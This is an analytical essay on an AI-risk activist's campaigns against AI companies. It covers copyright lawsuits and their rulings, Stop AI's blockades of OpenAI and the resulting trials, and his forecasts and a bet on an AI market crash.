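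Judges ruled differently on similar complaints in November 2024. One dismissed claims by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, and later that month another let a key claim by The Intercept go ahead, according to Nieman Lab's *Core copyright violation claim moves ahead in The Intercept's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024).

In October 2024 Ellen shared *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, a legal analysis by former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji (2024). US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. Balaji notes that a model rarely reproduces its training data closely, but its developer must copy that data to train it. He concludes that none of the four factors seems to favour ChatGPT, but warns that fair use depends on the individual case, so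 nobody can say in general when generative AI qualifies. Ellen titled his post *Ex-OpenAI researcher says OpenAI mass-violated copyright law*, a firmer conclusion than Balaji's.

In March 2025 Ellen linked to a *Map of all 40 copyright suits v. AI in U.S.* from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A year later, the site's *Latest U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies* (2026) showed 97. The newer plaintiffs included the music company BMG and a creator of 3D models. Ellen had expected lawsuits over data to spread in this way, and they did so without his fund.

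### Consent or a licence

Ellen wants far more than compensation. In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* (August 2024), he proposed that no machine should take data from people "without our free express consent" or learn more than one job. The second rule would require companies to give up general-purpose models.

Most campaigns by creatives ask for less than Ellen does. The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign, which started in January 2026, calls for licences and payment. European creatives who protested in 2025 wrote in an open letter that AI "can be a driver of progress" if it has a solid legal and ethical basis, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Join Growing AI Protest Movement Across Europe*. Even the complaint against Anthropic that Ellen quoted approvingly in *anthropic sued for copying books to train claude* is largely about lost income. The writers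 who sued objected that Anthropic had not bought a licence, and noted that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for licences.

Ellen says the creatives he talks with want no large models regurgitating their works. He may well be reporting them accurately, because an illustrator who would refuse any offer can still belong to an association that negotiates a price for all its members. A rule requiring consent would restrict AI companies severely if most creatives refused, but very little if most sold. His strategy so depends on refusals, while the organisations best able to pay for lawyers are often the ones most interested in selling.

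The same tension appears in a disclosure standard that Ellen and his collaborators promoted in Europe. Under *MILD* (Minimal Item-Level Documentation), a developer would list every work in its training data with details such as the title, the source and a hash, a short code computed from the file. A photographer could compute the hash of her own picture and search the list for it, without the developer having to publish the picture. Creatives would then have the evidence they need to sue. But the drafters also argued that MILD would protect companies from costly lawsuits and foster a market in lawfully sourced data, so it would help a company that wanted to keep scaling with licensed data.

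The EU chose a weaker requirement. Its July 2025 template lets developers describe some private datasets only in general terms and withhold commercially sensitive details, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. An illustrator can hardly use such a summary to check whether a particular drawing was in the training data.

Licensing also favours the richest companies. A fee that OpenAI or Google pays easily may be too much for a start-up or a university. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks developers have the better legal argument and suspects that the lawsuits are mostly attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks. If so, a few large companies will probably end up with licences and fewer rivals. Ellen might accept less competition, since he blames it for much of the industry's recklessness, but the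 remaining companies would be the ones he most wants to restrict.

### The case against allying with artists

Some safety researchers thought the alliance was a mistake even if it succeeded. In December 2022, after artists had protested against AI pictures on the portfolio site ArtStation, Matthew Barnett published *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on LessWrong. He used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose the technology to protect their work. He objected to backing their policies merely because these seemed better than nothing, but not to associating with them. His example of what to avoid was funding the artists' new lobbying effort, which a commenter identified as the Concept Art Association's. Ellen was talking to that association within months.

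Barnett argued that AI progress has several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and algorithms. If a law blocks one, companies continue with the others, so the law also changes what kind of AI they build. He thought limits on data might produce AI that is harder to align, because the training data largely determines what sort of program results, and copyright law would restrict the choice of data arbitrarily. A model that could learn only from works out of copyright might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers might also lose data they need, and a bad legal regime would be hard to replace. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, however, he thought it would be "desperate, but sensible" to help friendly groups pass poorly designed rules.

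One commenter shared his worry, adding that today's models learn human values largely by imitating what people write. Others replied that a rule should be judged by whether it hinders safety research more than it hinders building risky models. One of them doubted that it would, since the data most useful for alignment, such as ratings and direct feedback, is rarely public. Another thought artists had a fairer case than Barnett allowed, because they were asking for an opt-in or payment and nobody had proposed banning all copyrighted data.

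The most careful reply argued that the answer depends on where a limit on data and computing power is set. With present methods, developers might reach dangerous AI by brute force, using enormous amounts of both. With better theory they could do it with much less, though making it safe would take some additional resources. If the safe version would still need less than brute force, the best policy sets a limit between the two. A looser limit lets companies reach dangerous AI by brute force, and a stricter one can put the safe version out of reach. The commenter guessed that such a gap exists but called the overall conclusion uncertain. Nobody can say how strict a limit a copyright ruling would impose, and neither Ellen nor the artists choose their demands with this gap in mind.

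The companies have bought licences and carried on, so Barnett's harms have been about as small as Ellen's gains. Local opposition to data centres is a better example of allies with different motives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that it stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The residents were worried about water and electricity bills, not about AI in the abstract. Some of those projects will go ahead later or elsewhere, but companies cannot use them to train models until they are built.

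### What the courts decided

Judges have now ruled on enough cases to test whether copyright suits restrict training.

| Case | Decision | Cost to the developer | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | June 2025: training was fair use, keeping a pirate library was not | $1.5 billion settlement | None on existing models; Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | June 2025: fair use, on the evidence these authors gave | No damages for training | None |
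| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | September 2026: not fair use, on appeal | Legal costs that closed the company in 2021 | Ended Ross's product before any ruling |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | November 2025: the models contained copies of song lyrics | Damages, amount left open | Order covering nine songs |
| Kneschke v. LAION (Germany) | December 2025: copying a photograph for a dataset was lawful, on appeal | None | None |
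| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | November 2025: the model was not a copy | No damages for training | None |

In August 2024, Ellen singled out the case against Anthropic, hoping that such suits would hinder scaling. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of them from pirate sites was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He then let the authors sue as a class. Because US law sets damages for each work, Anthropic faced possible damages many times larger than the settlement it reached in August 2025. It agreed to pay roughly $3,000 a book in four instalments running to September 2027, according to The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker*. Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

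The sum is large for copyright but well under half of what Amazon alone invested in Anthropic in November 2024. The authors also gained no control over future models. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company may buy a printed book, scan it and train on the scan, so the ruling makes piracy expensive but does not restrict scaling. Plaintiffs have adapted by continuing to challenge how companies obtain text. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 accuse it of getting around technical protections.

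Meta won in the same month because of its opponents' mistakes. Judge Vince Chhabria thought training on books would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but the authors suing Meta had barely argued this and had little evidence for it. Ellen had warned against such poor preparation. The artists' suit over Stable Diffusion survived in amended form, despite technical errors that he had criticised. In August 2024 a judge dismissed some of its claims and let the rest proceed against Stability AI, Midjourney and others, as The Art Newspaper (2024) reported.

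The Ross case is the clearest American defeat for an AI developer. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, calls the case the first on AI training to reach a decision in a US appeals court. The judges found that 2,243 headnotes qualified for copyright protection and that Ross had used them to build a competitor to Westlaw.

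Mills reads the decision broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to try the reasoning on generative AI almost immediately. The decision does not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing most of the big cases. If those courts adopt the broad reading, every licence an AI company signs will make it harder for the others to copy for free. That would give creatives more income and bargaining power, but the companies would still be training. Lawsuits can evidently stop a small AI company, since Ross closed five years before it lost the appeal and blamed the cost of the suit.

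In Europe, two courts disagreed within a week about whether a model can be a copy. The High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, so a developer can apparently avoid that claim by training abroad. A Munich court then found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop, though the judgment can still be appealed. OpenAI can comply for nine songs without slowing down much. But if a model is legally a copy, a judge has a reason to order changes to the model itself, which no American court has done in these cases. That makes the Munich reasoning more useful to Ellen's strategy than Anthropic's $1.5 billion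 settlement.

In the other German case, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, for downloading his picture. The Hamburg appeal court held that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining covered the download, partly because the website had not forbidden it in a form that machines could read at the time. The ruling contradicts Ellen's claim that European law plainly forbids such mining. However, a study for the EU by Nicola Lucchi gives some support to his view of what the law ought to be. Lucchi found that legislators had meant the exception to be narrow, and that the opt-out "effectively treats silence as consent", as quoted in PC Gamer's *EU-commissioned study on generative AI and copyright*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exceptions cover for every member state. In 2025, it received its first case on generative AI from a Hungarian court,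 between the publisher Like Company and Google.

Record companies have come closest to making a developer replace its models. When Warner Music settled with the song generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would release licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. The lawsuit changed what Suno trains on, and the new models were to be more advanced than the old ones.

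## Protest against OpenAI and the plan for an AI market crash

In October 2024, Ellen published a short call to action against OpenAI on the EA Forum and LessWrong and helped Stop AI plan a blockade of the company's offices. He thought OpenAI was weaker than it looked and that pressure from many sides could bring it down. If OpenAI failed, he expected investors to pull out of the other AI companies too, which would give those companies' opponents a chance to restrict them.

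### The charge against OpenAI

Ellen accused OpenAI of breaking its word. He wrote that it had recruited researchers as a non-profit that promised safe AGI, then pushed out the safety researchers and became a for-profit company. Safety researchers used to say that they could improve things from inside and didn't want to lose the company's goodwill. Ellen thought they could no longer improve things that way, and that if they now stood by, everyone would learn that OpenAI could violate its charter without consequences.

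He suggested that readers explain their concerns in public, publish a demonstration of a GPT model going wrong, or brief politicians. They could also sue, complain to regulators and state attorneys general, or donate to a group that represents harmed communities. He told them to avoid smear campaigns and to make clear that they were targeting OpenAI's harmful activities. He argued, largely on tactical grounds, that critics needed to keep the moral high ground because OpenAI could outspend them in a fight over reputations. But he told readers not to tone down their criticism for fear of sounding extreme.

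One reader thought OpenAI's executives would stop only if the state made them, and so saw no use in sending them signals. Ellen said he didn't think much about the executives, but worried that everyone else would get used to the company's conduct. Another reader suspected that, leaving aside future risks, OpenAI was doing more good than harm so far. Ellen replied that the harms he wanted lawsuits to target would increase as the company grew, but he did not claim that they already outweighed the benefits.

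A court has since heard the complaint about the non-profit. Elon Musk sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The dismissal left open whether OpenAI had broken a promise, but it removed the biggest legal threat to the company's conversion.

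### The sit-in and the necessity defence

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both came from Pause AI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands and rejects lawbreaking. Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organisation, told Goldman that she had kicked them out because they wanted to use civil disobedience (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

They planned to sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office at noon on 21 October 2024 and stay until the police arrested them. After each release they would return, until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Ellen noted that climate activists had tried it with mixed results.

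His colleagues wrote in their press release that if they were acquitted, they might be able to block AI offices and data centres to their "heart's content". Ellen thought they would at least gain the legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI until it stopped causing increasing harm. Even that was too hopeful, because one jury's acquittal does not bind another jury.

Californian law also sets demanding conditions for the defence, including that the defendant faced an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Ellen's argument about extinction covers hundreds of years, which is hard to present as an emergency, but he said the defendants would also testify about imminent harms. The second condition was awkward for him in particular because he was publicly recommending lawsuits, lobbying and complaints to regulators, and a prosecutor could have used his list of honest actions against his colleagues.

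Ellen published the press release with his comments between the lines, several of which corrected it. His colleagues claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading entrances. Ellen thought such a group could trouble OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together. His colleagues cited a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. Ellen expected that most of those people did not feel strongly yet, since clicking on an answer requires no commitment. His colleagues also warned that AGI might arrive within the year, which he said made no sense.

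They also reported that experts put the risk of extinction at 14 to 30 per cent. Ellen objected that the range combined two different surveys, one of which had a self-selected sample. When a reader pointed out that the median in the larger survey was 5 per cent, he checked, found that 14 per cent was the mean, and corrected the text.

### The dispute over 99 per cent

The most contested line in the press release was the claim that AGI has a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction, on the grounds that nobody can prove it would never want something that leads to our extinction. Ellen called this a reasoning leap, but then defended the figure with Landry's argument that no control mechanism could keep AGI safe indefinitely.

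A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that readers would notice only the figure. They would look up what experts think, find that only a fringe believes it even among people worried about AI, and dismiss the whole text before reading about present harms. Thomas Kwa, who had criticised Landry's argument, wrote that even natural supporters in Pause AI would have to start by disagreeing with Stop AI about extinction. Another person replied that climate protesters have done well despite talking about extinction without much scientific support.

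Ellen accepted most of the criticism of the writing, said it would improve future texts, and partly blamed haste. He stood by the number and argued that critics should look for a false premise or a faulty step instead of relying on what insiders thought of the conclusion. That is a fair standard for a research paper, but a passer-by reading a leaflet won't check a derivation. His 99 per cent also applies "over a long enough period", while his colleagues gave no period, so most readers would take the figure as a forecast for their own lifetimes. In the same post he called asking people for such probabilities "a lousy epistemic process". The survey's mean of 14 per cent would have been alarming enough and much easier to defend.

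Others objected to the blockade itself, which one commenter thought would make the cause look unintelligent and low-status in Silicon Valley. Another replied with the theory of Roger Hallam, a British climate activist, that a protest makes people think about a cause even when they say they support it but can't stand the protesters' methods. According to this theory, disruption also attracts the few people willing to take risks and forces the authorities either to let the group grow or to overreact.

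### What became of Stop AI

The necessity defence failed in a case about a later blockade. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, the police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

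Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor in her late sixties, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Her side wanted Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, and in November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. The court quashed it the next month. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts. It was not persuaded that the danger justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). The judge then dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF. She went to jail in August to serve about half of a 14-day sentence.

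Before a hearing in November 2025, Kaufmyn spoke publicly of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", KQED reported. Ellen had dismissed timescales like that and wanted to base the defence instead on harm that OpenAI was already doing. A jury might have found that argument easier to believe, though the offer of the pavement would have weakened any version of the defence.

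The blockade attracted little attention until Kaufmyn was jailed for it. About 20 members came to a press conference on the morning she was due in court, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. After she reported to jail, Democracy Now! introduced her as "believed to be the first person jailed" for protesting against the development of AI, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported her claim that the wrong person was in jail. Hallam's theory predicts something like this, but there is no sign that the blockade slowed OpenAI down.

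Stop AI says it removed both its founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still counted Reichstadter as affiliated with the group at the time of the trial. In late 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Kirchner then disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He was still missing the following June.

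In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home, and Stop AI condemned the attack. The group said the suspect had once asked on its public forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when he heard that it would. By then Stop AI had five co-leaders, and Goldman reports that it was still protesting at the companies' offices. Its stated demand was a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025).

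Ellen's name does not appear in the press coverage of the trial or of the group's leaders. He had probably stepped back by then, but it is unclear when.

Few people who fear extinction have followed Stop AI's example. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) uses his case to describe the gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures.

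### How a crash was supposed to help

Ellen hoped that investors would put more pressure on OpenAI than a small group protesting at its gate could. OpenAI was on course to lose $5 billion in 2024, and he said it needed new funding for computing power at least every ten months. In April 2025 he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. Competitors such as DeepSeek in China pushed prices down by offering free or cheap models that many users found good enough.

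A reader asked why a $5 billion loss would make OpenAI shrink when the whole industry was already spending about $600 billion a year more than it earned. Ellen compared the AI companies to the dot-com companies of the 1990s. Investors fund losses as long as they expect the company to break even or to sell their stake to someone more hopeful, and they stop once they doubt both. He thought that if even OpenAI had to fire engineers and cut its computing, investors elsewhere would try to sell before others did, and start-ups would go bankrupt.

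The companies would then lose political influence. Their executives would be busy saving the business, journalists would turn against them, and politicians would have less reason to listen to them. Ellen thought creatives, workers and other groups harmed by AI could use this short period to get existing laws enforced and new ones passed, including limits on computing power.

He admitted that a crash would make rules aimed specifically at AGI harder to pass, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. He accepted this because the other restrictions would make general-purpose models hard to develop commercially anyway. He also preferred a crash to a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten governments. His reasons were that nobody knows when such an accident will come, a model that could cause one would already be dangerous, and the companies might still find backing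 to build a supposedly safer version.

Seth Herd, a commenter on LessWrong, complained that Ellen's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (April 2025) did not say how anyone might take advantage of a crash. Ellen conceded that readers wanted a solution as well as a problem. He ended his series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* with a post on mobilising quickly. He wrote that building a large movement takes time because organisers have to listen to many communities, agree on a campaign and train people. If a crash was close, he wanted to rely on groups that could mobilise their existing supporters.

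Another commenter thought the US government would rescue the companies, especially given competition from China. Ellen disagreed, but said he might change his mind if the military expanded its contracts or the government provided money on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act. Anthropic's $200 million defence contract is tiny by comparison. But the Justice Department's support for OpenAI in court suggests that the government can help the companies without paying them.

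The step from a crash to lasting rules is the weakest part of the plan. The dot-com crash ruined many companies, but Amazon survived it and became far more powerful. Ellen himself observed that Google and Microsoft can pay for AI out of other profitable businesses. A crash might therefore destroy OpenAI or Anthropic and leave the richest competitors with cheap chips and plenty of engineers to hire. The companies' opponents also haven't had to wait for a crash, since residents have stalled data centres worth billions during the boom.

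### The forecasts

Ellen has changed his forecasts several times, and they do not all concern the same event.

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | At least 80 per cent: within five years, AI investment and share prices fall sharply for three months or more |
| Later in 2024 | Above 90 per cent for the same event |
| After the US election of November 2024 | Back to 80 per cent or more |
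| Spring 2025 | About 40 per cent for a crash during 2025, with no exact criteria |
| April 2025 | The bubble most likely bursts by 2027 |
| May 2025 | A crash is likely by 2029; about 25 per cent that he wins a bet on one by the end of 2026 |
| Later | 12.5 per cent that he wins the bet; a crash is still "fairly likely" |

In October 2024 he wrote that the market would crash in the next few years. He later edited the post to say that he no longer thought a crash "so likely", because the incoming Trump administration had ties to technology investors and seemed ready to commit fully to AI. He still put the probability of a crash above 80 per cent, down from above 90.

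### The bet with Marcus Abramovitch

In spring 2025 Ellen offered to bet on a crash at long odds. One reader thought the odds were so long that they implied optimism about AI. Another replied that a sensible bettor asks for the best odds he can get, whatever he believes. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, negotiated different terms, which the two men published in May as *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

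- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

If *p* is the probability of a crash on these terms, Ellen's expected gain is $25,000 × *p* − $5,000 × (1 − *p*), or $30,000 × *p* − $5,000. He breaks even when *p* is one in six. At his original estimate of one in four, his expected gain was $2,500. Abramovitch put the probability at about 4 per cent, which gave him an expected gain of $3,800, so each had reason to accept.

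When Ellen lowered his estimate to one eighth, the bet became an expected loss of $1,250, as he acknowledged, but he kept to it. He also regarded it as a hedge, because he meant to give any winnings to an organiser who would rally communities against the weakened companies. $1,250 is a reasonable price for that hedge, since he would have had the money just when he thought it could do the most good.

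Ellen had lost the bet by early 2026. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, about eight times the threshold, and Anthropic had also easily passed its threshold. A commenter on LessWrong calculated that both companies had already earned enough in January and February to pass the 2026 thresholds as well. Ellen could not have won even if all electronics had failed for the rest of the year, because he needed to meet two criteria and Nvidia's revenue counted for only one. Abramovitch agreed, said he had asked for payment, and offered to make a similar bet again.

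The result is weak evidence about Ellen's forecast for 2029, because the bet measured revenue and his forecast is mainly about investment. He thought the most plausible crash was one in which investors withdrew while most customers kept their subscriptions, so he could have lost $5,000 even if the crash he expected had happened. He had first proposed criteria based on investment, such as a steep fall in venture capital deals. Abramovitch wanted to avoid figures that interest rates, tariffs or a single huge funding round could distort, and they compromised. A reader noticed the mismatch at the time, and Ellen agreed that the revenue criteria were "rather indirect".

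Investors have not withdrawn so far. In April 2025 Ellen took OpenAI's latest funding round, which valued the company at $300 billion, as a sign that investment could not grow much further. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was preparing for a public offering that could be one of the largest in history. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached about $25 billion in February, and Anthropic's was $14 billion, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025.

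A company that sells below cost can increase its revenue and its losses together. In July 2026 Amazon had to offer extra yield to sell $25 billion of bonds, which Fortune described as a warning sign about the AI boom. An investment crash by 2029 is still possible, but Ellen's estimate of 80 per cent looks too high after two years in which customers and investors did the opposite of what he expected. In October 2024 he wrote that if companies began earning billions from large models, which he did not expect, the world would be locked into "a trajectory toward extinction". Companies now earn billions in revenue from these models, though not necessarily in profit.
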